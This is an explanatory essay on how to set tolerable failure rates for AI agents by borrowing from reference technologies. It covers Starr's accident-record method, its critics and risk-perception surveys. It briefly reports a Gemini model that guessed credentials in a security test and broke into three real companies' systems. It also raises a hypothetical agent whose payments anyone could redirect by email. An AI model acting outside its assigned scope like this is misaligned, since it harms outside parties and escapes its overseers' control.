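# Choosing a reference technology to set acceptable failure rates for AI agents

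## What a tolerable failure rate is and why it is borrowed

A tolerable failure rate is a limit on how often a technology may do a given kind of harm before the people responsible for it must change it or stop using it. Regulators have long used such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The question of where to set them now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages, running code or moving money, with little or no human approval of each step. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of four British regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of its users. Agents will sometimes act wrongly, and someone has to decide how often to tolerate that. One shortcut is to borrow the limit from a reference technology, which is an existing technology, product or kind of worker whose tolerated rate of harm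 becomes the standard for the new one.

Suppose a company's payments agent handles 1,000,000 tasks a year at 3 minutes each, or 50,000 hours of work. Its serious failure is an irreversible payment of $10,000 to the wrong party. Only an agent that makes no payments is certain never to do this, so the company has to tolerate some number of these failures above zero. To set that number, it has to decide which harms count and how severe they are, what amount of use to divide them by, and what to compare the resulting rate with.

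### Harms, exposure and comparison

Suppose 2,000 of a million payments go wrong in a year. The bank recalls 1,900 of them the same day, 90 arrive late and cost a 50-dollar fee each, and ten each send 10,000 dollars to a stranger, with no way to get it back. Counting every error gives a failure rate of one in 500, while counting only the irreversible ones gives one in 100,000. These errors differ in severity, which here means how much money goes missing and whether anyone can recover it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how risk management applies to general-purpose AI, reports that safety-critical industries express the extent of harm as severity multiplied by likelihood. For the ten irreversible payments, that product is 10 cents a task. A single misdirected payment of 100,000 dollars would also come to 10 cents a task,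 but a small firm that could absorb ten separate losses over a year might not survive one large one. A limit therefore has to specify the severity it applies to, as well as any average loss.

A count of failures also means little without the amount of use. The failure rate is the number of harmful failures of a stated severity divided by the amount of use, which is measured in an exposure unit such as an hour, a mile, a task, a course of treatment or a year of one person's use. If the unit is a task, a limit of one serious failure in 100,000 allows this agent ten a year. If the unit is an hour of work, the same limit allows one failure every two years, because the agent works only 50,000 hours a year. The choice of unit can also make a system look worse when nobody is worse off. If a faster version took one minute per task and still misdirected ten payments a year, its failures per hour would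 triple while its failures per task stayed the same. For payments, the task is probably the more sensible unit, since the time the agent spends on an invoice doesn't matter to the supplier. But anyone who borrows a limit from aviation, where the unit is the flight-hour, has to convert it.

Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clerks handling the same million payments would have misdirected 40, and the company's older, rule-based software would have misdirected two. An agent that misdirects ten makes a quarter as many errors as the clerks but five times as many as the software. AI developers already disagree about which baseline to use. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models, and they warn that a moving baseline can let the total risk climb unnoticed. If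 each new version of the payments agent is allowed to be 20 percent worse than the one before, ten failures a year can grow to about 25 after five versions, even though every version passes its test.

### Failing a task and causing harm

Most of the numbers that people quote about AI agents measure how many tasks they complete, but the tasks left over are not all failures in the sense used here. Suppose one agent completes 97 percent of the million payments. Of the other 30,000, it leaves nearly all in a queue for a clerk and misdirects ten. A second agent completes 99 percent but misdirects 50 of the other 10,000. The second agent completes more payments, but it also misdirects five times as many, which matters more to the people who lose the money.

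Harm can also come from a task that the agent completes. An agent that pays a forged invoice has followed its instructions, but the money is still lost. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a news report on recent incidents, describes a real case of harm outside the assigned task. During a cybersecurity test, one of Google's Gemini models guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise, and got into the systems of three real companies. A score for solving the exercise would not include the intrusion.

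Developers of the most capable models have mostly relied on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe these as levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, with what a model can do used as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. This may be reasonable when the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon. It is of little use to the payments company, because its agent is plainly capable of sending money to the wrong account and the company needs to know how often that will happen.

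### Accepted risk and acceptable risk

Accepted risk is the level of risk that people live with. Acceptable risk is the level they ought to tolerate, or would tolerate on reflection, given the benefits and the alternatives. The two can differ. If clerks have misdirected 40 payments in every million for decades, that rate is accepted, perhaps only because nobody ever counted the errors. Once a cheap automatic check of the account holder's name comes on the market, the same rate may be hard to defend.

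In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) points out that people do not accept or reject risks in isolation. They choose courses of action that carry risks. Someone who decides to drive home accepts the risk of that drive in view of its purpose. The same person may take a greater risk to overtake a slow car, or a smaller one by waiting until well after the bars close. A level of risk that seems fine in one setting can look horrendous in another, so Fischhoff suggests that the phrase "acceptable level of risk" might best be avoided. He notes that the British Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, preferred the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept for the time being, until a better trade-off is available.

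His most telling example concerns two people who live beside the same chemical plant. One is a middle-aged worker who chose to live there for the cheap housing and short commute, and the other is a child whose parents could not afford to move away when the plant arrived. They may face the same risk, and a rule that caps the risk at the plant's boundary treats them alike, but it would be odd to say that both found the risk acceptable. Similarly, a company that installs a payment agent to save on wages has chosen its risk, but a customer whose account it draws on may never have heard of the agent.

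### Three routes to an acceptable level

The revealed preference method infers acceptable risk from what people and societies have put up with in the past. The engineer Chauncey Starr applied it to technology in 1969. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein set out his premise in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*: by trial and error, society has arrived at a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. An analyst who accepts this premise gathers figures on harm and benefit for a set of established activities, looks for a pattern, and uses it to estimate how much harm would be acceptable from a new activity with a given benefit. Engelmann and Renn describe that last step as extrapolation from historically accepted hazards to new ones. For the payments agent, the analyst would compare decades of losses from misdirected cheques and transfers with what those ways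 of paying were worth to the people who used them. The method depends almost entirely on the premise about trial and error, because without it the analyst could not treat accepted risk as acceptable risk.

The other source of evidence is what people say when asked directly. Measures of acceptable risk obtained this way are called expressed preferences. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, name the two sources as recorded statistics and psychometric surveys. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) doubted Starr's assumptions, so in *How safe is safe enough?* they ran a comparable analysis on questionnaire answers. In such studies, respondents judge how risky an activity is now and how risky it should be, and researchers relate those judgements to other features of the activity, such as whether it is voluntary and how much dread it evokes. The payments company could similarly tell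 its customers what the agent saves them and ask how many lost payments in a million they would tolerate. But customers may not have a settled view. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a critical guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cautions that on new and complex questions the wording can considerably shape the values people express.

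In a formal cost-benefit analysis, the analyst puts a value, usually in money, on everything good and bad that each option would bring and compares the totals, without relying on past practice or opinion surveys. Suppose ten irreversible payments cost a company $100,000 a year. A second check that prevented five of them would save $50,000 a year, so the company should buy it at $40,000 a year but not at $150,000. The tolerable failure rate is the rate that remains when the next safeguard would cost more than it saves. This method works fairly well for lost money but less well for harms without an obvious price, and Ziosi and colleagues judge it poorly suited to safety-critical settings where uncertainty is high.

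Fischhoff raises a different objection, that many such analyses ignore who bears the losses. They count an action as acceptable if the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. In the example, the totals are the same whether the missing 10,000 dollars belonged to the company or to a customer who must bear the loss under the contract. Under Fischhoff's stricter test, a technology has a societally acceptable level of risk only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He concedes that applying this test would take compromises.

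### Why agents invite borrowing

Revealed preference depends on a history of use, and agents have hardly any. Companies have let AI systems move money or edit records without step-by-step approval for only a few years, and nobody has yet gone through the long trial and error that Starr's premise relies on. Agents therefore have no accepted failure rate, and an analyst who wants one must take it from another technology.

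The short record also makes it hard to learn how often an agent fails. If the payments agent goes a whole year without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials) gives 95 percent confidence only that its true failure rate is below three in a million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tasks without a serious failure. That is 3,000 years at the agent's present volume, and the company would replace the model many times in that period. Laboratory tests only partly fill this gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites work in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time when researchers made small changes to the form of the request.

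As of December 2026 no major jurisdiction appears to have set a numerical failure rate for AI agents, so a company cannot simply look one up. Levy and Perl reviewed the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, China's sectoral rules and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and found that none of them puts a figure on acceptable risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close in form. One of its sample formats for a risk estimate, reproduced by Ziosi and colleagues, pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, but has the letters X and Y where the numbers would go. The AI Act is still taking effect in stages, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, puts its full effect in 2028. The EU maintains that its rules already give regulators the tools they need,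 but Soares reports that legal experts question how far those powers extend. In Britain, according to the law firm Ashurst, regulators in each sector take a principles-based approach and apply their existing frameworks flexibly to agents.

Engineering cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl insist that this is a value judgement, which a competent authority must make in public before anyone tests the system against it. They compare it to setting a speed limit, which implies a certain number of deaths that society has agreed to accept in exchange for being able to travel. Although their main point is that somebody ought to decide the figure, they borrow the aerospace baseline of one failure in a billion operating hours for their own worked example, an automatic emergency braking system for cars.

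According to Fischhoff, a fixed acceptable level would give designers a clear target, let a regulator's technical staff check compliance without making ethical decisions case by case, and let the public judge its protection without mastering the technical details. A borrowed number offers all of these benefits and has a precedent. In their 1980 guide, Fischhoff and colleagues call looking to the past in this way bootstrapping, and treat it as one of three families of method, alongside the judgement of technical experts and formal analysis. They argue that choosing among the three is already a political decision, because each family favours particular interests and solutions.

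The precedents also differ from one another. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the risks that Americans face and the standards that government and independent bodies apply to them, it found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Fischhoff thought this was right, because activities differ in their benefits, in who bears the risk and in what else people could do instead. A payments company that adopts the failure rate accepted for airliners is therefore judging a 10,000 dollar loss by a standard based on the benefits of flying and the consequences of an aircraft losing control.

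## Starr's 1969 calculation from accident records

Chauncey Starr's 1969 article in *Science* applied the revealed preference method to American accident statistics, considering only accidental deaths. Starr was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had earlier run Atomics International, which developed nuclear reactors. Otway and Cohen quote his two starting assumptions. The first was that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths that technologies cause. The second was that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to predict what people would accept later.

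### Deaths per hour and dollars per year

Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure. If 200 million people each spend an hour a day in cars and 50,000 of them die in crashes in a year, the rate is 50,000 deaths over 73 billion hours, or about 0.7 deaths per million hours. He measured benefit as the activity's average annual value in dollars to each person involved. For a hobby such as skiing, he used what a typical participant spent on it, and for something like electricity, he used its contribution to a person's income.

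Starr then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a chart means that risk is proportional to some power of benefit, and the line's slope is that power. He drew one line for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and another for involuntary ones. The involuntary line had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Including motor vehicles is debatable, because a commuter with no bus has little choice about driving, while a family on a Sunday outing can choose not to drive.

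Both lines seemed to have a slope of about three, so tolerated risk appeared to rise with the cube of benefit. An activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as deadly and still be tolerated. Starr saw the same pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. The voluntary line was about 1,000 times higher than the involuntary one, which suggested that people would accept about 1,000 times as much risk from something they chose as from something imposed on them.

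Starr also found that the risk of dying from disease seemed to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. If about one person in a hundred dies of disease each year, that is roughly one death per million hours of life. Starr plotted the death rate from car travel over time and found that it had fallen as more people travelled by car, then levelled off slightly below the rate for disease. Since nearly everyone travelled by car by then, he thought this level probably reflected society's true judgement of how much risk the benefit was worth.

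With these results, an analyst could set a limit for a new technology from only its value to people and whether they could avoid it. If people tolerate one death per ten million hours from an involuntary technology worth $1,000 a year to each of them, the limit for a new one worth $500 a year would be an eighth of that, or one death per 80 million hours. If people could choose whether to use the new technology, the limit would rise to one death per 80,000 hours.

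### The dispute over nuclear power

Starr tried his approach on nuclear power, which was then a young industry with a short accident record. By his count, conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who wrote a column for the *Washington Post*, attacked this calculation in January 1970. In his account, Starr assumed that four deaths a year was the balance society had struck between the costs and benefits of electricity, and then used it as a criterion for nuclear plants. Starr put the damage from a reactor catastrophe at ten fatal cancers in a million people. A plant that had a catastrophe every two and a half years would then meet the criterion, since it would average four deaths a year. The owners' investment would set a stricter limit than the deaths, because a reactor had to run for at least 30 years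 to justify its cost.

Lederberg thought that these were the wrong questions for a risk analysis. Nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and at 500 the same criterion would require 125 years between catastrophes. Starr had also left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations. Lederberg also denied that people could weigh the risks of electrocution and nuclear accidents in the same way. A householder who fears electrocution can pay for safer wiring and better appliances, and this spending gives some idea of how much people value the extra safety. Someone who fears nuclear accidents can't buy comparable protection, and Lederberg wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate to avoid the risk.

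Starr protested that Lederberg had missed the point. He said he had not tried to prescribe social values or argue for nuclear power, and had used the electricity figure to show that protecting a large investment can require more safety than the public demands. He added that he had stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory, and that he had counted only deaths because this was the first phase of what should be a fuller study.

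This is probably a fair account of what he intended. But Otway and Cohen say his work aimed to find hypotheses and criteria for national decisions about acceptable risk, so a reader could understandably take the nuclear example as one of those criteria. Anyone who uses a death rate from existing power stations to work out how often a reactor could fail has produced a target, even without recommending it. In a letter to Starr, Lederberg complained of the "possible mischief" of playing this game with nuclear safety, and suggested that widgets would have been a less troublesome example.

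Starr conceded in a later letter that the nuclear example had led to a controversy he had not intended. He considered the real issue to be whether money spent on reducing the public's exposure to radiation would do more for public health if spent elsewhere. He supposed that every tenfold cut in exposure would add 10 percent to the cost of power. For a million-kilowatt station, which might supply a million people at $100 each a year, one such cut would cost $10 million a year.

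In his reply, Lederberg (1970) welcomed their agreement on the central issue but refused to base policy on the ill-defined and sometimes irrational values implied by other public health decisions. He thought the country was stupid not to spend more on preventing car accidents, but he doubted that savings on electricity bills would fund this. By the end, the two men were arguing about what the next dollar spent on safety would buy, which past death rates alone cannot settle.

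### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen re-examined Starr's figures in 1975, in a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the research institute IIASA. Other writers had begun to cite his formulas as though they were laws of human behaviour, and Otway and Cohen found the results oddly neat given the limits of the method. They kept his data and used a computer to find the best-fitting lines.

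For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary line included a point for natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the benefit axis because he had assigned them no benefit. When Otway and Cohen dropped that point, the line through the remaining three had a power of roughly six. On these slopes, doubling an activity's benefit multiplies the tolerated risk by about 3.5 if the activity is voluntary and 64 if it is involuntary, compared with eight for both under Starr's cube rule.

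With the new slopes, the factor of 1,000 also no longer holds at every level of benefit. Parallel lines on a logarithmic chart stay the same distance apart, so if both slopes are three, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is constant. Lines with slopes of 1.8 and 6 get closer together, cross and then move apart. The table shows what happens if people tolerate 1,000 times as much voluntary as involuntary risk when the benefit is $500 a year. That starting point is assumed for the example, and the slopes are Otway and Cohen's.

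| Annual benefit per person | Voluntary risk as a multiple of involuntary risk, equal slopes | The same multiple, slopes of 1.8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 54 |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 |

In this example, the lines cross at a benefit of about $2,600 a year. Above that, people would supposedly tolerate more risk from things imposed on them than from things they chose, which is hard to believe. An analyst converting a voluntary risk into a limit for an involuntary one would need a different factor for each level of benefit, and some of those factors would make no sense. Otway and Cohen called any numerical relationship drawn from these data speculative, but they accepted that people care about having some control over the outcome and being able to avoid the risk.

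Starr had compared accident rates with miners' total wages, but miners would be paid something even if their work were perfectly safe. Otway and Cohen estimated the pay for basic services in coal mining at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it from the wage, leaving the part that might be compensation for danger. Accident rates rose roughly linearly with this remainder.

Subtracting $2.00 from the hourly wage, as Otway and Cohen did, can turn Starr's cubic relationship into a linear one. If one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4.00, the second miner's total wage, which is Starr's measure, is 1.6 times higher, and the cube of 1.6 is about four. After subtracting $2.00, the remainders are 50 cents and $2.00, which also differ by a factor of four. If the better-paid miner has four times as many accidents, accidents therefore rise with the cube of the total wage but in a straight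 line with the remainder.

Even the remainder probably overstates danger pay. Otway and Cohen cite guides to setting industrial wages in which hazard accounts for at most 10 percent of the total, or 40 cents of the miner's $4.00. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, so something other than risk was affecting wages. Two other researchers, Connolly and Mazur, added figures from other kinds of mining and from various states, and concluded that the data did not justify inferring any general relationship between risk and wages.

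The benefit figures were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of national output per head. He based this on the correlation between energy use and national output, and on the roughly 35 percent of the country's energy that went into making electricity. Otway and Cohen used another reasonable method, crediting electricity with the entire $25 billion output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industry, and got only about $100 a person. They did not claim that either figure was right. But if tolerated risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in tolerated risk, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary activities.

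Otway and Cohen were less critical of the disease yardstick, which they thought might be valid even though they saw no obvious mechanism for it. Participation in car travel had grown about sevenfold as the risk fell. But disposable income had also grown about fourfold after inflation, so people may have bought cars because they could afford them rather than because the risk fell.

Otway and Cohen concluded that Starr's results depended too much on the assumptions and the handling of the data, and that simple formulas linking risk to benefit probably do not exist. The same caution applies to their own fitted lines, because with so few points, moving one can change a slope a great deal. Their sixth-power relation is therefore no better as a law than Starr's third-power one. They say that the data do not really justify fitting curves by computer, and they did it only to give the cube rule an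 impartial test.

### The price of a life in wages

Economists have used the same kind of wage data to put a price on risk, without looking for a power law. Suppose workers in a dangerous job have an extra one in 1,000 chance of dying each year and earn $200 a year more than similar workers in a safe job. A thousand of them together receive an extra $200,000 for one extra expected death. Economists call this $200,000 the value of a statistical life. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* gives an example in which people pay to remove a risk. If 10,000 people each face a one in 10,000 chance of death and would each pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

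A cost-benefit analysis of deadly risks needs a figure like this to put a dollar value on a life. But early estimates from American wages differed about tenfold. The economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen arrived at about $200,000 a life, and another estimate from the same period was about $2,000,000. If a safety device costs $1,000,000 for each death it prevents, a regulator would reject it using the lower figure and require it using the higher one.

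The risk measurements were part of the problem. The Cato Institute's 1977 article *Safety at Any Price* reports that in Thaler and Rosen's data, guards and doorkeepers faced fourteen times the risk of accidental death that fishermen did. Fishing is usually among the most dangerous jobs, so the figures probably reflected something besides the danger of the work. If the risks are wrong, dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives the wrong price for a life, even if the wage records are good.

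Analysts also disagreed about what to measure. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of the costs and benefits of health, safety and environmental programmes and found that the studies differed considerably in how they valued lives. Under the human capital approach, the value of a life is the earnings that a person loses by dying early, so a pensioner's life has almost no value. The alternative is to estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in their own chance of dying.

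The wage method also assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could get safer ones. In a town where the mine is the only employer, a low premium for danger may mean only that the miners have nowhere else to work. That premium is even harder to apply to people who live near the mine, since they get no extra pay and never agreed to the risk.

### Borrowing from the past in general

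Starr's method is one of several that Fischhoff and colleagues call bootstrapping. Another is the risk list, which ranks activities by how dangerous they are. A typical list gives the number of cigarettes, miles by car or hours in a coal mine that would each add one in a million to a person's chance of dying. Such lists usually imply that anyone who accepts those risks should accept a new one of the same size. But they leave out the benefits of each activity, and they present the risks one at a time. Someone who accepts a hundred risks of one in a million has taken on a total risk of about one in 10,000.

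The method of implied preferences uses laws and regulations instead of accident records. If an agency has required a device that costs $1 million for each death it prevents and rejected another that costs $5 million, an analyst may infer that society values a life at somewhere between those amounts. One advantage is that officials made these decisions deliberately. However, legislators write laws in haste and bargain over them, and one committee may not know what another has decided. Two laws may therefore imply very different values for a life, and the analyst has no good reason to prefer either.

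Lederberg was drawn to a natural standard, which is a limit based on the exposure people would have had anyway. He told Starr that he would find it reassuring if the Atomic Energy Commission limited the public's exposure to a fraction of natural background radiation, because this would avoid much of the argument about how much harm each dose does. Such a limit doesn't depend on the wisdom of past governments or consumers. But natural radiation may itself do harm, and the dose from a power station adds to it. Many hazards, such as misdirected payments, also have no natural background rate.

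All of these methods leave the analyst with choices that can change the answer, such as which period to look at. Driving became much safer over the first half of the twentieth century, so a limit based on records from the 1920s would be far looser than one based on records from the 1960s. If the risk is still falling, even the most recent records evidently don't show a level that people have settled on and are happy with.

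Another question is how broadly to define the technology. In *Note on Starr's analysis*, Lederberg wondered whether to group all knives together or sort them by blade length and sharpness. Suppose that a million kitchen knives cause ten deaths a year and 10,000 hunting knives also cause ten. The annual rate is ten deaths per million for kitchen knives, 1,000 per million for hunting knives and about 20 per million for all knives together. A new knife that caused 100 deaths per million would look very safe compared with hunting knives, but unacceptable compared with kitchen knives or all knives together.

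The unit matters for a similar reason. If an aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour and a car travelling at 50 have the same death rate per hour, the aircraft is ten times safer per mile. Starr's use of hours therefore made fast transport look more dangerous than deaths per mile would have. Hours make sense for comparing ways to spend an afternoon, but a traveller who has to reach a particular city would do better to compare the risk of whole journeys.

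An analyst can also preserve a pattern by adding variables. If the activities do not fall on one line, the analyst can divide them into voluntary and involuntary and draw two lines. If they still do not fit, the analyst can divide them again by how much people dread the hazard, or by whether the deaths come one at a time or all at once. Some of these distinctions may matter to people, but Starr's involuntary line had only three usable points, and fitting a line already means choosing its height and slope. With so little data, almost any extra distinction will improve the fit, and no points are left to test it.

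Even a perfect pattern in the accident records would not show what alternatives people had. A town might reasonably have accepted a dirty coal plant when the alternative was no electricity. The plant's death rate stays in the records as a risk the town accepted, even after a cleaner plant becomes available at the same price.

Averages also hide who bears the risk. Starr divided benefits by the number of people involved and deaths by the hours of exposure, so his chart would look the same whether or not the people who died were the ones who benefited. A power station may serve a million customers while most of the deaths are among miners and families living downwind. The customers' willingness to pay for electricity is weak evidence that the miners' families think the exchange is fair.

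The most serious difficulty is inferring acceptable risk from accepted risk. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people made decisions based on how dangerous they thought it was. Shipyard workers in the 1940s handled asbestos every day, and many did not know it could kill them. An analyst who treated their death rates as evidence of their preferences would conclude that they were remarkably tolerant of risk. The inference works only if people knew the risks, had other options and had enough power to change things they disliked.

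In a private note on Starr, Lederberg raised a related problem about benefit. He would have said that the value of an activity to a participant equals the money it costs plus the value of the risk. A skier who spends $500 a year and also risks a broken neck must think that skiing is worth more than $500. Starr seemed to him to claim that the value of the risk rises in step with the money spent, and Lederberg saw no evident logical basis for this. He allowed that Starr was probably right in some cases to deny that the risk far outweighed the money, such as when the danger changes without visibly affecting what people spend. But he added that people may misjudge the danger, and that for some the thrill is part of the benefit.

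Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that the search for an objective method was doomed and could blind analysts to the values they were building into their analyses. In *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), Fischhoff treats formal analysis as a valuable aid to decisions if people understand its limits. He separates the ethical judgements analysts make when they set the terms of a study from the scientific judgements they make when they carry it out. Starr's decision to count only deaths was partly an ethical judgement, and his estimate of what electricity contributes to income was a scientific one.

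### What can be said for the records

Accident records reflect decisions that people made in the world, not in the artificial conditions of a laboratory. Otway and Cohen put this advantage first in their discussion of the method. A family that buys a car pays for it and lives with the danger, whereas someone who tells an interviewer how much risk would be acceptable gives up nothing by answering. If people say they would never accept a level of risk that they have taken every day for years, an analyst should at least ask why.

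Starr was also more careful than many who cited him. His 1969 article listed the three results under the heading "Conclusions", but there and in two later papers he referred to them only as interesting points. Otway and Cohen say that he attached proper caveats and did not put much stress on the formulas. They complained that other people had come to rely too much on the mathematics because it was elegant.

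Fischhoff and colleagues thought that past decisions in markets and politics provide important guidance, and they recommended improving future ones by reforming product liability and telling workers and consumers more about the risks they face. They also recommended using several methods together, since each tends to miss something. A preference inferred from accident records is more convincing when people knew what they were choosing and had alternatives.

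The records still have a fairly modest use despite the criticism. If a proposed limit would allow 100 times as many deaths as a similar technology that people already use, its sponsors should have to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as a much larger benefit. But the tenfold uncertainty about the value of electricity is a reason not to use Starr's chart to choose between a limit of one death in a million hours and one in two million.

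Otway and Cohen planned to keep working with accident records, using more variables and theories of behaviour, and to run psychological surveys alongside. Surveys can measure what people believe the risks and benefits are, which accident records don't show.

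## The 1978 survey that asked people what risk they would accept

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein carried out their 1978 survey of expressed preferences with Stephen Read and Barbara Combs. The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon. They considered 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to bicycles and food colouring, and judged how dangerous each one was, how much good it did, and whether it ought to be safer.

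### From a rating to an acceptable level

One group of participants rated risks and another rated benefits. The details here come from *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the study with nearly the same instructions. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each activity, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the lowest item. The benefit group used the same method to score each item's benefits, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignored the deaths. Swimsuit sales, for example, counted as a benefit of swimming.

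Both groups then judged whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one that was "good enough", meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. For each activity they did not rate as acceptable, participants wrote down how many times safer it would have to be or how many times riskier it could be.

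These answers give the risk adjustment factor, which is how many times safer an activity must become to be acceptable. An answer of "five times safer" gives a factor of 5, "acceptable" gives 1, and "twice as risky would be fine" gives 0.5. The researchers combined the answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, so that one very large answer has less influence. For factors of 1, 1 and 8, the geometric mean is 2, while the ordinary average is 3.3.

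The acceptable risk is the perceived risk divided by the factor. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the risk group gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and a factor of 7.9, so the acceptable risk is 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3. But everyone had to give the least risky item a 10. Taken literally, the respondents wanted cars to be safer than the safest item on the list, though they probably didn't realise this.

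The scale also has no exposure unit. Participants rated the risk of driving as a whole, not per mile or per hour. An analyst can apply a factor of 7.9 to deaths per year or to deaths per mile, but the two lead to different policies. Halving driving would roughly halve deaths per year but leave deaths per mile unchanged.

In the 1978 survey, participants wanted more safety in half of their judgements, found the present risk acceptable in 40 percent, and would have allowed more risk in 10 percent. If society had reached a nearly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, as Starr assumed, most of the answers should have been "acceptable". Slovic and colleagues take this result as a sign that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have struck that balance.

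Participants saw little systematic relationship between the 30 activities' benefits and their existing risks. After the researchers adjusted the risks to acceptable levels, more beneficial activities tended to have higher risks, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had first rated risks and 0.31 among those who had first rated benefits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Differences in benefit accounted for about 18 and 10 percent of the variation in acceptable risk, based on the squares of these correlations. With only 30 activities, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.31 about one time in ten.

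Slovic and colleagues count such results as support for Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from highly beneficial activities. The claim seems right about the general direction, but the relationship is too loose for an analyst to set a risk limit for a new technology based on its benefit.

### Dread and unknown risk

The participants also rated each activity on nine seven-point scales. They rated whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, whether it was new, and whether the harm was immediate or delayed. They also rated how well the people exposed understood the risk and how well scientists did. The remaining scales covered whether the risk killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people felt a gut-level dread of it, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal.

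Many of these ratings rise and fall together. For instance, activities that people see as voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. Two dimensions, now usually called unknown risk and dread risk, accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the nine ratings. A risk is high on the unknown dimension if it is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. It is high on dread if people fear it instinctively and think it could kill many at once.

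The 1978 study called its first dimension technological risk and its second severity, but the division was less tidy than it sounds. The first dimension accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the second for 21 percent. The dread rating was slightly more closely tied to the first than to the second. Voluntariness belonged to the first dimension in 1978, but in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data it was linked about equally to both.

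Nuclear power shows how much these qualities can matter. *Rating the Risks* compared how League members, students, members of the Active Club (a service club) and risk experts judged the same 30 items. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but people saw them as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. Nearly 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

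The experts' ratings of risk closely followed annual deaths, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. A lay panel could therefore set very different limits for two technologies that kill the same number of people. According to Slovic and colleagues, dread is the most important dimension here. The more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risk reduced and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it.

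Some analysts try to allow for this with a formula that gives an accident killing *N* people a weight of *N* to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that each kill one. If *a* is 1.2, it counts about two and a half times as much. Slovic and colleagues doubt that any such formula is enough. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor killed nobody immediately, so the formula would give it a weight close to zero, yet it greatly affected the whole nuclear industry. They suggest that people also treat an accident as information about future trouble. For the payments agent, a mistaken five-dollar payment could matter a good deal if it revealed that anyone could redirect the agent's payments by emailing it.

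### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber put the questions to a more varied group of Americans in August 2013. They recruited 83 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and removed eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. The survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3.

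People still ranked the activities in much the same order, even though the second study came 35 years later and used a different kind of sample. The rank correlation between the two studies was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation in the nine characteristics, but dread had become relatively more important. Nuclear power had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unknown risk.

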